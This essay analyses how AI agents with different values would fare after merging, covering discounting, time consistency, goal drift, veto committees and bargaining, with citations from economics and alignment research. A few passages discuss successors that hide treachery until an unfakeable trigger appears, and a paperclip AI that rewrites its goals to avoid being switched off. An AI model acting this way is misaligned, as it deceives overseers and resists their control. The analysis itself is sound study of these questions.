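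People differ far more than this. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021), a survey of the economics of this problem, cites a study of about 7,000 students in 53 countries. Their estimated annual discount rate ranged from 14% in Australia to 1,567% in Bosnia and Herzegovina. (At a rate of 100%, a benefit loses half its value for each year of waiting.) Nobody knows how patient future AIs would be, but AIs built for different purposes could easily differ too.

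### How discounting moves the weights

Let x0, x1, x2 and so on be the resources that go to paperclips in each period, and y0, y1, y2 those that go to thumbtacks. Let β1 and β2 be the discount factors. The merged goal is a weighted sum of two discounted streams:

U = w1·[u(x0) + β1·u(x1) + β1²·u(x2) + …] + w2·[u(y0) + β2·u(y1) + β2²·u(y2) + …]

The terms for period t are w1·β1^t·u(xt) and w2·β2^t·u(yt). The merged agent therefore divides period t's resources as if the parents' weights were w1·β1^t and w2·β2^t. Both weights shrink over time, but the impatient parent's shrinks faster. With equal starting weights, the ratio of the patient parent's weight to the impatient parent's is (0.99/0.98)^t, which doubles about every 68 periods. It reaches 2.8 to 1 after 100 periods and about 26,000 to 1 after 1,000.

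When parents disagree about the facts, weight shifts toward the one whose beliefs predict better, so a parent that has lost weight can regain it through a lucky run of evidence. If they instead discount the future at different rates, the ratio of their weights shifts only toward the more patient parent, and both parents know this before they merge.

The thumbtack AI's share of the resources also depends on how quickly returns diminish. The table assumes that a fixed amount arrives in every period and that the agent can't store it.

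| Period | Ratio of weights | Thumbtack share, √x utility | Thumbtack share, log x utility | Thumbtack share, −1/x utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 2.8 to 1 | 12% | 27% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 26,000 to 1 | 0.00000015% | 0.004% | 0.6% |

With linear utility, thumbtacks get nothing from period 1 onwards.

Equal weights are a poor deal for the thumbtack AI if it brought half the resources, because it never gets more than half of any period's supply and soon gets much less. It should ask for a larger share early on as compensation. *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) shows that when a group divides a new cake at every moment, an efficient division gives impatient members a larger share at first and a smaller one later. If our two AIs have logarithmic utility and each owns half of every period's supply, free trade between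 them would lead to the same division as a merged agent with weights of one third for paperclips and two thirds for thumbtacks. The thumbtack AI then starts with 67% of the supply. Its share falls to half after 68 periods, 42% after 100 and 0.008% after 1,000. Both AIs prefer this division to splitting every period's supply equally.

The merged agent also becomes more patient as it ages. With equal weights and logarithmic utility, its discount factor starts at 0.985, midway between its parents' factors. It rises to 0.987 after 100 periods and is within a millionth of 0.99 after 1,000. In Gollier and Zeckhauser's model, the group's discount rate is an average of its members' rates, with more weight on members who tolerate fluctuations in their consumption better. The patient members' consumption grows, and so does their weight in the average, on the usual assumption that richer agents tolerate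 fluctuations better.

The opposite happens in the extreme case where the patient member can't tolerate any fluctuation. It won't give up anything now for more later, and the impatient member's preferences alone determine how the group treats time. The impatient member then has nobody to borrow from, so it keeps its later consumption.

### Who is still consuming in the long run

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey considered a society whose members differ in patience. He conjectured that the most patient would eventually own all the capital and everyone else would live at subsistence level. Pakhnin notes that Ramsey left out the details of the model, and that John Rae and Irving Fisher had suggested similar ideas earlier.

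Truman Bewley worked out one version of the details in 1982. In his economy, as Pakhnin describes it, people can borrow against everything they will ever own. The less patient borrow to consume more now and spend the rest of their lives repaying. In every Pareto optimal allocation, only the most patient keep consuming in the long run, even if the difference in patience is tiny. If periods are years and two discount factors differ by one part in a million, the ratio of weights doubles about every 700,000 years.

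An impatient partner's share of resources can reach zero or only approach it, depending on how much the partner values the last bit. Under logarithmic utility, the thumbtack AI always gets something. If utility is instead log(1 + x), the last bit is worth only a finite amount. With one unit of resources per period and equal weights, the thumbtack AI then gets nothing from period 69 onwards.

In Robert Becker's 1980 model, the impatient fare better in the long run because nobody can borrow. The most patient people still end up with all the capital, but the others can't borrow against their future wages, so they always consume at least part of what they earn. The outcome isn't Pareto optimal, since both groups would be better off if the patient could lend to the impatient.

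A full merger is closer to Bewley's economy than to Becker's, because each parent hands over everything it has and keeps no wages that the merged agent can't trade away. The parents could imitate Becker's ban by reserving a tenth of every period's supply for thumbtacks, but the thumbtack AI itself would object. If it received the same benefit in every period forever, the benefits after period 1,000 would make up less than two billionths of the total value to it, so it would trade that part of the reserve for a tiny amount of supply today.

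If the supply in our logarithmic example grew by more than about 1.02% per period, the thumbtack AI would eventually receive more resources each period, even as its share fell towards zero. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, show why this can't last when growth has diminishing returns. Their planner chooses how much of a productive resource, such as a stock of capital, to consume and how much to leave to grow. The stock settles at the size where the extra growth from one more unit equals the most patient member's discount rate. Total consumption then stays constant, and in the limit the most patient member gets all of it.

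### When both partners must share one future

So far the merged agent could give paperclips and thumbtacks different amounts of resources in each period. Some goods can't be divided this way. If both parents care about the same forest, they have to agree on a single plan for how much of it to cut and when. Economists call this common consumption. Since both parents get the same thing, the impatient one can't be left with little while the patient one has plenty, but there is a different problem.

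Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that if members' discount factors differ at all, every Pareto efficient way of combining their preferences is either dictatorial or time-inconsistent. A dictatorial rule follows only one member's preferences. A time-inconsistent agent makes a plan and later wants to change it despite learning nothing new.

In an example from the working version of the paper (Jackson and Yariv, 2011), Constantine and Patience are a couple with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 who maximise the sum of their utilities. They can each have a benefit of 10 today or 15 tomorrow. Today's benefit is worth 10 + 10 = 20 to them together, and tomorrow's is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are delayed by a day, the sums are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. But the next day they face the original choice and take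 the 10.

Giving the merged agent a single discount factor between its parents' factors would make it consistent, but it would sometimes refuse a change that both parents want. Suppose one parent cares only about the present, with a factor of 0, and the other counts all periods equally, with a factor of 1. A proposal adds 1 unit in the first period, takes away 6 in the second and adds 6 in the third. Both parents value this change at 1. An agent with the average factor of 0.5 values it at 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and turns it down. The proof gives a similar proposal for any discount factor that doesn't belong to one of the members.

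Voting doesn't help much. With three or more members, and no majority sharing the same discount factor, majorities can prefer plan B to A, C to B and A to C. Pakhnin describes a way to avoid this cycle, which is to let members vote only on one another's ideal plans. The ideal plan of the member with the median discount factor then wins, but nobody can propose a compromise.

#### Sixty social planners in a laboratory

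To see how people handle such conflicts, Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, asked 60 subjects to choose payments on behalf of groups of three other people. The researchers assigned each group member a discount factor and simulated delay by reducing any later payment to what it would be worth to that member today, so nobody had to wait for the money.

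In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9. A payment of 105 now would be worth 105 to each of them, while 160 one period later would be worth 32 to the first and 144 to the second. The subjects also faced the same choice with both payments delayed by a period, which made the earlier payment worth 21 and 95 and the later one worth 6 and 130. The third member got 80 in every case. More than a third of the subjects chose the earlier payment in the first version and the later payment in the second.

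Over several such pairs, 75% of the 60 subjects were present-biased, meaning they became more patient when both options moved further into the future. Only one subject was consistent, and the rest made the opposite switch or showed no clear pattern. If everyone had chosen at random, the chance of finding so many present-biased subjects would have been about 1 in 10^28. Just under a third of the subjects chose as if they cared only about the total payoff, and the others also put some weight on equality.

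Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that this experiment did not test time consistency. A test would have to let the first period pass, pay the group what it was due, and then ask the subject to choose again. The subjects never revisited an earlier plan, so the results show that their preferences depended on how far in the future the payments were, but not that they would have abandoned a plan.

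### An agent that remembers when it began

Millner and Heal make a similar objection to the theorem. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency also includes time invariance, a separate property that requires an agent to rank possible futures the same way whatever the date. A single agent with a constant discount factor has both properties. For a group whose members have different discount factors, a non-dictatorial weighted sum can have either property, but not both.

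A group that keeps the same weights at every date and counts periods from the current date is time-invariant, but it will want to revise its plans. The group is time-consistent if its weights at date t are proportional to w1·β1^t and w2·β2^t, and Millner and Heal prove that no other weights make it time-consistent.

Constantine and Patience can therefore keep to their plan by letting their weights change. After one day, Constantine's weight is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. Taking the 10 is then worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13, and waiting for the 15 is worth 15 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 13.35, so they wait, as planned.

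A merged AI can do the same if its goal counts time from the date of the merger. The formula at the start of this section already counts this way, so an agent that follows it never wants to change its plan. The theorem is a problem only for a merged agent that restarts the count.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives a related result for artificial agents that serve several people or goals. Engineers often give such an agent a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. If the goals have different discount factors, no Markovian reward can combine them while satisfying a set of plausible conditions, so the reward must also depend on the past. Pitis proposes a scheme that needs only one extra parameter for each goal.

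The agent doesn't have to remember much, because it can update the weights one period at a time. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2016) derives a rule that multiplies each weight by its owner's discount factor, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Alcalá calls the rule "quite relentless" because a weight that reaches zero stays there forever. A positive weight never reaches zero, but it can get arbitrarily close.

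#### Should the impatient partner get a second helping?

Millner and Heal defend the moving weights with a story about identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner gives them equal shares. When the planner returns ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers on a wild life, while Bertha has saved. A time-invariant planner would ignore the past and take some of Bertha's savings to make the sisters equal again, while a time-consistent planner would leave them alone. Millner and Heal expect most people to think that Ada should live with her choice.

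They also show that a planner who put constant weights on each twin's utility over the whole period since the inheritance, including utility already enjoyed, would make the same choices. Such a planner would give Ada less now because she has already had more, so the changing weights needn't mean that the planner cares less and less about her.

Some evidence suggests that real households work this way. Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study by Abi Adams and colleagues, in which data on household spending clearly ruled out a single shared discount factor with fixed weights. Weights that change over time in the way the consistent rule requires fit the data much better.

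Heal and Millner give another reason why the original plan might survive, even if the planner cannot bind itself. The plan is renegotiation-proof: no later revision can make one member better off without making another worse off. If such a revision existed, the members could have included it from the start, so the original plan would not have been Pareto optimal. If every change needs unanimous consent, at least one member will therefore refuse any proposed revision.

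This argument works well for a group of people but less well for a complete merger, because no parent remains afterward to refuse. The protection then has to come from the merged goal, so the patient parent should check before the merger that the goal contains a starting date.

### What happens at the next merger

Suppose a third AI arrives in period 100, when the ratio of the paperclip weight to the thumbtack weight has moved from 1:1 to 2.8:1. If the pool follows the consistent rule, the merger does not change this ratio. Thumbtacks therefore have a smaller relative weight in the new bargain than in the first, and that weight keeps falling afterwards. The third AI brings new resources, so both older values may gain from the merger, but the pool divides its gains according to the current weights.

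If each merger instead reset the two weights to equality, their ratio would never exceed 2.8 to 1 over ten mergers spaced 100 periods apart, compared with 26,000 to 1 without resets. With logarithmic utility and a fixed supply shared between the two values, thumbtacks would have 27% of it just before the tenth merger, rather than 0.004%.

A rule that rescales every value's utility to a common scale at each merger could cause such a reset by accident. The patient parent would lose from the resets and, if it expected them, would demand a larger initial weight. Heal and Millner find it disturbing that replanning rewards impatience and penalises patience. Replanning is also wasteful. Pakhnin reports a result by Jean-Pierre Drugeon and Bertrand Wigniolle about a planner who weights two people equally at every date and knows it will keep doing so. If the two have the same utility function, they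 get equal amounts in every period, however much they differ in patience. Both would prefer a deal that gave the impatient one more now and the patient one more later, but the planner can't trust its later self to honour it.

The thumbtack AI wouldn't do any better by staying independent and merging later. Suppose each AI has logarithmic utility and starts with 100 units of a resource that doesn't grow. The thumbtack AI does best by spending 2% of its remaining units each period, and the paperclip AI by spending 1%. After 100 periods, they have about 13 and 37 units left. If weights are proportional to resources, the thumbtack AI can now claim only about 27% of the weight in the merged goal, down from 50% at the start. An impatient agent has less to bargain with in a later merger, whether it spent its resources independently or through the pool.

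An impatient AI that has just joined has more weight than an equally impatient one that merged long ago. If another AI with a discount factor of 0.98 joins in period 1,000 and brings half the resources, its values start with a large weight, while the equally impatient thumbtack value has almost none left. If impatient AIs kept joining, some impatient values would remain well served, though each would be well served only for a while.

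The long-run outcome depends on the highest discount factor in the pool. A merger can raise this factor by adding a more patient value, but can lower it only if the pool drops a value altogether. A high discount factor could therefore give the minority value M a large share, even though its weight was only about 0.00005 after ten mergers. Suppose M has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other eleven values have 0.98. With logarithmic utility and a fixed supply, M would receive half of everything after about 980 periods, and eventually nearly everything. But if a later partner has a discount factor of 0.995, M will in turn lose its share to that partner.

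### Having had enough and being forgotten

By its own standards, the impatient parent doesn't lose from this. The thumbtack AI would give up nearly 600 million units of value in period 1,000 for one extra unit today. If it negotiated well, it got what it wanted early on, and the merged agent's later neglect of thumbtacks is part of a deal it preferred to the alternatives. The change follows from the parents' original goals, so it isn't value drift.

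The thumbtack value still ends up with almost no influence. In period 1,000 almost nobody makes thumbtacks, and an observer arriving then would see an agent devoted to paperclips. Whether repeated merging leads to homogenization depends on how varied the world is in these later periods, and thumbtacks having been plentiful early on doesn't make it more varied.

The difference matters more when the value concerns living beings. Suppose the impatient parent cares about the welfare of a human population and discounts it by a factor of 0.98 per period. It gives welfare in period 1,000 about two billionths of the weight it gives welfare today, so it would trade away the lives of people in that period for a small improvement in the lives of people today. The people in period 1,000 don't share in the benefits the parent has already had, and they don't regard their own lives as worth less than their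 ancestors' by that factor.

The parents are unlikely to fix this by bargaining. The impatient parent won't give anything up for a guarantee that protects its value in the distant future, and the patient parent has no reason to offer one. Someone else would have to insist on one, or the impatient parent would need a preference, separate from its discounting, that its value never disappear.

Pakhnin describes a proposal by Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke, who study common consumption and treat each later generation as a separate party with its own preferences and a positive weight. The planner then has to respect a preference only when every member of every generation shares it. Under this weaker condition, the planner can use one constant discount factor and be consistent without being a dictator. If everyone has the same utility function within each period, any factor above the least patient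 member's is acceptable, so a planner for parents with factors of 0.98 and 0.99 could use 0.985. If their utility functions differ, as they do for paperclips and thumbtacks, the result holds when the planner is more patient than the most patient member. The two parents would have a reason to reject such a planner, since it might turn down a plan they both prefer at the time of the merger.

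## Whether a merged agent keeps its goals

The robot that favours the better predictor and the agent that favours the patient parent both follow the deal their parents made. A merged agent might also change in ways that nobody agreed to, and how likely that is depends on its design. The parents could give it one fixed weighted goal, or make it a committee in which each parent has a representative with a veto.

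### Why a fixed goal keeps its small terms

An agent judges any change to its goal by the goal it has now. Suppose the merged AI gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4, and owns the 100 units of wire and 100 units of sheet metal from the earlier example. It makes 1,000 of each item, for a score of 1,000. If it dropped thumbtacks from its goal, it would make 1,200 paperclips and nothing else. That outcome scores only 720 under its present goal, so it has a reason to keep the thumbtack term and to stop others from removing it.

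The strength of this reason depends on how much the agent values the term. In the ten-merger example, the starting agent would drop M for a gain of about 0.3% in its resources if it has square-root utility, and for any gain if it has linear utility. With logarithmic utility, it would not drop M for any gain.

Miller and colleagues mention the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's suggestion that an agent might change its utility function if storing it used a lot of resources. A weight and a short formula take up almost no memory. But if M's utility function needed a detailed model of human minds, an agent that gained very little from M might prefer an approximation that used fewer resources.

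### Copying errors

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), people could build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They call values locked in once the range that powerful actors might adopt has narrowed sharply and is very unlikely to widen again. An earlier definition by Riedel, which appears in the overview *what is lock in*, fits mergers more closely. Under that definition, a singleton whose values never change has locked them in.

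Finnveden and colleagues also suggest an arrangement close to a merger, in which parties with different values could design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems enough power to enforce it.

Random copying errors are the easiest threat to deal with. If the agent stores several copies of its goal and repairs damaged ones by majority vote, the chance of a lasting error falls exponentially with the number of copies. Suppose each copy of a given bit has a 1% chance of flipping between repairs. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 repairs, and with nine copies, about once in 80 million. The agent can protect its calculations in the same way by running each step several times.

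This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies have to be far apart. A meteor that hits one computer destroys every copy stored on it. But random errors are no more likely to hit a small weight than a large one, so M needs no extra copies.

### Successors that the agent can't fully check

Error correction doesn't help if the agent's goals change while it is working correctly. The agent has to learn about the world, and it will probably want to build more capable successors. If its goal is a separate formula, learning may not change it. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that human values seem to be a mixture of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If an AI's values are like that, new experiences might occasionally shift them.

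One proposal is for the agent to keep unused copies of its original self and start them up for hard or important decisions. It could present the facts to several copies in different orders and check whether they reach the same verdict. Copies that have learned little could supervise those that have learned a lot. The agent could also test each successor in simulated situations, including some in which the successor would benefit from treachery.

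A successor might still behave well until it saw a signal the testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of a very large number. For such cases, Finnveden and colleagues propose constant supervision, or tools that let the testers read the successor's internal workings.

These checks may protect a small value less well than a large one. Finnveden and colleagues think a group might reasonably hand control to an AI that mostly shares its values, if the alternative is a long series of imperfect handovers between human generations. But a successor that lacks M also mostly shares the merged agent's values. In the square-root example, it would do about 99.9% as well as a faithful successor, as measured by the merged agent's own goal, so it would pass a test that tolerates errors of 1%.

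If each successor had a 1% chance of losing M in this way, and the agent built each one from the last, M would have only about a 5% chance of surviving 300 handovers. Building each successor from the stored original would stop the losses from accumulating. M's parent should also ask for a separate test of M's term.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage and about defence against rebels and natural disasters. They are less sure about drift and about alignment, the problem of giving an AI the intended goals. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of change. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they consider 20% a fairly safe minimum for that probability.

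The exception for aliens matters here because the argument concerns an institution with no rival of comparable strength, and a merged agent faces such a rival each time it meets a new merger partner. Lock-in of this kind could therefore begin only after the mergers had stopped.

### Goals whose concepts stop making sense

An agent may also discover that its goal refers to something that doesn't exist, which is known as an ontological crisis. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI that wants as many souls as possible to reach heaven, and then works out that there is no heaven.

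A merged agent might not treat the discovery that souls don't exist as a crisis. Suppose half its weight is on souls in heaven and half on paperclips. After the discovery, every option scores the same on souls, so the agent makes only paperclips. An agent that cared only about souls might look for the nearest substitute, because it would have no other goal to pursue.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a goal as one or more minds that can judge new situations. In a merger, each parent could leave a copy of itself to interpret its term in the merged utility function. It may be hard to tell whether such a mind has drifted or has only responded sensibly to new facts, and several copies might disagree. An institution that feared drift enough could stop investigating philosophical questions, or halt technological progress altogether. It would lose any benefits of the new knowledge and might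 fall behind rivals that kept learning.

### Allies who want the goal changed

An agent can also agree to a change that its original parents would have strongly opposed. Miller and colleagues argue that a rational AI changes its goal only when it expects the change to serve its present goal better, usually because other agents will then treat it better.

In one story, a paperclip AI fears that its programmers will switch it off. They wouldn't believe a mere promise, so it rewrites itself to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity as a third goal. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

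This first change helps the original goal, but a second can reverse it. In another of their examples, a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI ally and both adopt a goal that weights the two items equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

Suppose the allies own the wire and sheet metal from before, and the third AI owns the same amount. After a war, the allies could make only 400 paperclips and 400 thumbtacks, which they score at 400. If they give in, the three AIs can make 2,400 thumbtacks. The allies score that at 1,200 under their present goal, even with no paperclips, so they give in.

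The former paperclip AI now works to rid the universe of paperclips, although it agreed to both changes to its goal. Neither change is value drift, since each was the right choice under the goal the AI had at the time. But under its original goal, the AI would have rejected the two changes together.

Miller and colleagues propose a protective clause. The paperclip AI should accept the first change to its goal only if the new goal also makes it refuse any later change that is worse by its original goal. The allies would then turn down the third AI's demand, because war leaves 400 paperclips and surrender leaves none. If the third AI won't offer better terms, the thumbtack AI ends up with 2,000 fewer thumbtacks than it would without the clause. If the third AI can see the clause in advance, it may never make the threat.

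The clause may also make allies harder to find. A thumbtack AI has less reason to trust a partner whose old goal keeps a special status, and it may suspect that the partner has hidden a program to restore that goal later. Miller and colleagues expect AIs to search for such programs even in themselves, in case a past self planted one. Two parents who watch a new agent being built can avoid some of this suspicion.

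Extreme competition could leave AIs with little of their original goals. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs with the same technology, all short of resources, where being slightly less competitive than the neighbours is fatal. An AI attracts allies by caring more about treating them well, so each AI gives up a little more of its original goal. Eventually each puts almost all the weight in its utility function on whatever helps it survive, and the survivors may have nearly the same utility function. A clause protecting an original goal, such as making paperclips, would probably keep its weight above zero, but not by much.

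That would homogenize values without any mergers. However, the argument assumes the AIs fail to coordinate to limit the competition. AIs that can merge could probably coordinate, unless some can secretly break an agreement.

### A committee with vetoes

If every parent gets a protective clause, each has a veto over changes to the merged agent's goal. The second design extends the veto to everything the agent does.

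In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) describes a committee whose members must all agree before it swaps one pizza for another. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will swap a plain pizza for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse, so it keeps whichever it has. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning it doesn't rank every pair of options. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would be willing to swap back and forth.

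A committee that never accepts a swap that makes a member worse off can't be led to pay for a series of swaps that returns it to where it started. Wentworth shows that such a committee can reproduce any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. A market is one example. Traders never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so what the market as a whole will accept depends on which traders have become rich over time.

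The veto protects minority values. M's representative can block a proposal whether M's weight is 0.5 or 0.00005, so the committee never chooses to leave M worse off. But every other representative also has a veto, so if each of twelve representatives independently has a 90% chance of gaining from a proposal, the committee accepts only about 28% of proposals.

### Why the members might sell their vetoes

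Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such a committee would be. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that its members can all gain by giving up some of their vetoes in advance. In their example, the two of them have to share a pizza, and their utilities are:

| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
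| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Wentworth and Lorell receive three offers, each of a random topping, and swap only if both prefer the new pizza. Wentworth vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and Lorell vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. No utility function fits these choices, because it would have to score anchovy the same as both mushroom and pepperoni, but pepperoni higher than mushroom.

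Before the offers arrive, they can sign a contract in which Wentworth agrees to let anchovy replace mushroom and Lorell agrees to let pepperoni replace anchovy. This might favour one of them, so they let a random draw decide whether each veto lapses. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The contract then only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, which both prefer.

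If they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings, Wentworth should give up his veto with probability 1 and Lorell should give up his with probability 7/9.

| Final pizza | With both vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

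Each person's expected utility rises from 3.02 to 3.07. Whatever the result of the draw, a single utility function now describes the committee's choices.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that this is true in general. If a committee prefers B to A and can't rank C against either, some contract of this kind benefits its members. If no such three options exist, the committee already acts like a utility maximiser. Committees should therefore tend to become single maximisers, unless bargaining fails.

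The paper presents this as an informal argument and lists its weak points. The argument assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The second assumption is odd unless a designer, or a process like evolution, sets the terms for them.

M's representative would sign such a contract only if M gained on average. But it would lose its veto by signing, and would then have nothing to bargain with in situations the contract didn't cover.

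### Looking ahead without a contract

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that its argument covers only one decision rule, in which members who never look ahead can each veto a change. An agent that knew it could later swap anchovy for pepperoni would accept anchovy in place of mushroom without a contract. Thornley had proposed giving an AI incomplete preferences so that it wouldn't resist being switched off, and Wentworth and Lorell's argument threatened that proposal.

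Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that an agent can avoid the loss by following a rule that looks ahead. Of the plans still open to it, the agent discards any that it likes less than another. Among the rest, it avoids any plan that it liked less than one it has already passed up. An agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could foresee.

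Petersen also argues that the agent's preferences remain incomplete. A hungry and thirsty mule may be unable to rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay. If unexpected options appear, the agent may have to choose as if it had ranked some things it can't compare. Petersen proves a limit on the extent of this behavior.

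Wentworth replied in the comments that the rule merely makes the agent complete its preferences at the start, because the agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as though it had a full ranking. Petersen answered that the agent was willing to pick any of several plans, and might pick a different one if it faced the same choice again. Petersen also stressed that the proofs concern a single agent, and thought deals between subagents would be a major obstacle for a committee.

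The two arguments are compatible because they are about different kinds of agent. Wentworth and Lorell assume an agent made up of members who can bargain but lack foresight when they trade, while Petersen assumes an agent that has foresight and no separate members. Parents who merge could build either kind.

But Petersen's agent gives M little protection, because it chooses freely among plans it can't compare. If it can't compare a plan that gives everything to L with one that gives M a share, it may choose the first plan every time. The committee protects M by keeping the status quo unless everyone agrees to a change.

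### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has proposed keeping the parts of an agent distinct while giving them rules for making decisions together. In *Coalitional agency*, an early post on the idea, he begins with Bostrom's argument that agents tend to protect their existing goals. In 2025 Ngo developed the proposal into a sketch of an agent made of smaller agents that compete and cooperate under rules that make honesty the best policy for each of them.

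Ngo objects to the weighted sum because each parent has to report its own utility function and may gain by lying. Two people sharing a cake can avoid this problem if one cuts and the other chooses. Each can then secure a piece worth at least half by their own standards without trusting the other. Parents can't foresee every decision a merged agent will face, so Ngo thinks they should bargain over procedures like this one rather than over outcomes.

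In the sketch, members bet in a prediction market on what will happen, bid for the right to carry out a plan, and settle disagreements about values by random ballot, in which each member's favourite option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

Random ballots would help M. After the ten mergers, M has 1/20,480 of the weight, and with linear utility it gets nothing if the coalition has a fixed goal. If the coalition instead used the weights as votes and divided its 1,024 units equally among a million random ballots, M would win about 49 of them. That would give it about 0.05 units, as much as its parent originally contributed.

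The ballots would also waste resources. In the metals example, if 60% of the votes were for paperclips, the ballots would lead to about 720 paperclips and 480 thumbtacks, whereas a merged agent could make 1,000 of each. The members could avoid this by agreeing to vote for the best use of each metal. Ngo expects such deals, but warns that they would encourage members to start with extreme demands.

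By Harsanyi's theorem, a coalition that doesn't maximize some weighted sum of its members' utility functions must be missing gains for them. Ngo accepts this for ideal bargainers but thinks the ideal is a poor guide because agents can lie and break promises. Nobody has yet shown that bargaining agents would settle on the procedures in the sketch.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove related results about when every member of a coalition can gain. They describe an agent by the probabilities it assigns to possible outcomes, and define its utility for each outcome as the logarithm of that probability. If a coalition averages its members' probabilities, which amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide, it can't make one member better off without making another worse off. If it instead raises each member's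 probabilities to the power of that member's weight and multiplies them together, every member can gain, but only when there are at least three possible outcomes.

With three outcomes, a compromise is possible. Suppose each of two members assigns 70% probability to a compromise, 29.9% to its own alternative and 0.1% to the other's. Multiplying their probabilities with equal weights gives the compromise about 95%, and each member's expected utility rises from −0.62 to −0.53.

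Some groups can't achieve this with any positive weights. Lee and colleagues also note that when an agent gains by joining a group, its own subagents may not gain. This applies to M in every merger after its first, because M then has subagents.

### What it costs to protect a small value

The veto protects M most firmly, but it also forgoes the most gains because one member can block a gain for the other eleven, so the members have a strong reason to bargain it away. Random ballots guarantee M a small share for as long as the voting rules last, but they reduce specialisation somewhat. A fixed weighted goal wastes nothing and can survive accidents, but it may give M no resources, and a later partner can offer the others something in return for removing M.

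M's parent would probably do best with a fixed goal and two narrow additions: a reserve of resources for M, and a protective clause that applies only to changes of goal. With square-root utility, setting aside 0.05 units for M lowers the starting agent's score by only about 1.5%, and after ten mergers the same reserve is only 1/20,480 of the pool. How much the parent would lose by including the clause is harder to estimate, because that depends on whether a later partner dislikes M enough to fight over it.

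## Three bargainers and the order in which they merge

Even a parent that protects its value with a reserve and a clause can get a poor deal if it merges at the wrong time. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol get a prize worth 1 if all three agree on how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. Each cares only about their own share and has linear utility.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how rational parties would settle a problem like this. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party would get if no deal were made. For every possible deal, subtract each party's disagreement payoff (d) from what the deal gives that party (x), and multiply the gains together:

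(x1 − d1) × (x2 − d2) × (x3 − d3)

The parties settle on the deal with the largest product of gains over their disagreement payoffs, which are all zero here. An equal split has a product of 1/27, or about 0.037. Giving Carol half and the others a quarter each has a product of 1/32, or about 0.031. The equal split has the largest product of any division, so each party gets a third.

Nash derived the product from four conditions. The deal must be Pareto optimal, parties in identical positions must get the same, and the result must not change when options nobody chose are removed or when one party's utility is rescaled. Doubling all of Alice's utilities doubles every product, so the same deal still has the largest one. The parties therefore don't need a common unit, which they would need if they added their utilities.

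They carry out the deal by building a merged agent that divides the prize in fixed shares, because maximizing a weighted sum of linear utilities wouldn't reliably produce that division.

### Two merge before the third arrives

Now suppose that Alice and Bob first merge into an agent that will split whatever it wins equally between their goals. This agent then bargains with Carol. With only two bargainers, the product is largest when each gets half. Carol gets 1/2 and Alice and Bob get 1/4 each, so Alice and Bob each lose a twelfth of the prize by merging.

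John Harsanyi described this joint-bargaining paradox in 1977. In *Bargaining and membership*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga repeat the common explanation that the merger turns two "rights to talk" into one, which benefits the outsider.

The result holds under several formulas. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, compared five rules that economists had devised for players who already belong to blocs. In bargaining problems, all five give the outcome that maximises the Nash product after raising each player's gain to the power of one over the size of that player's bloc. When the parties divide a fixed prize, each bloc gets the same share, whatever its size, and identical members split their bloc's share equally.

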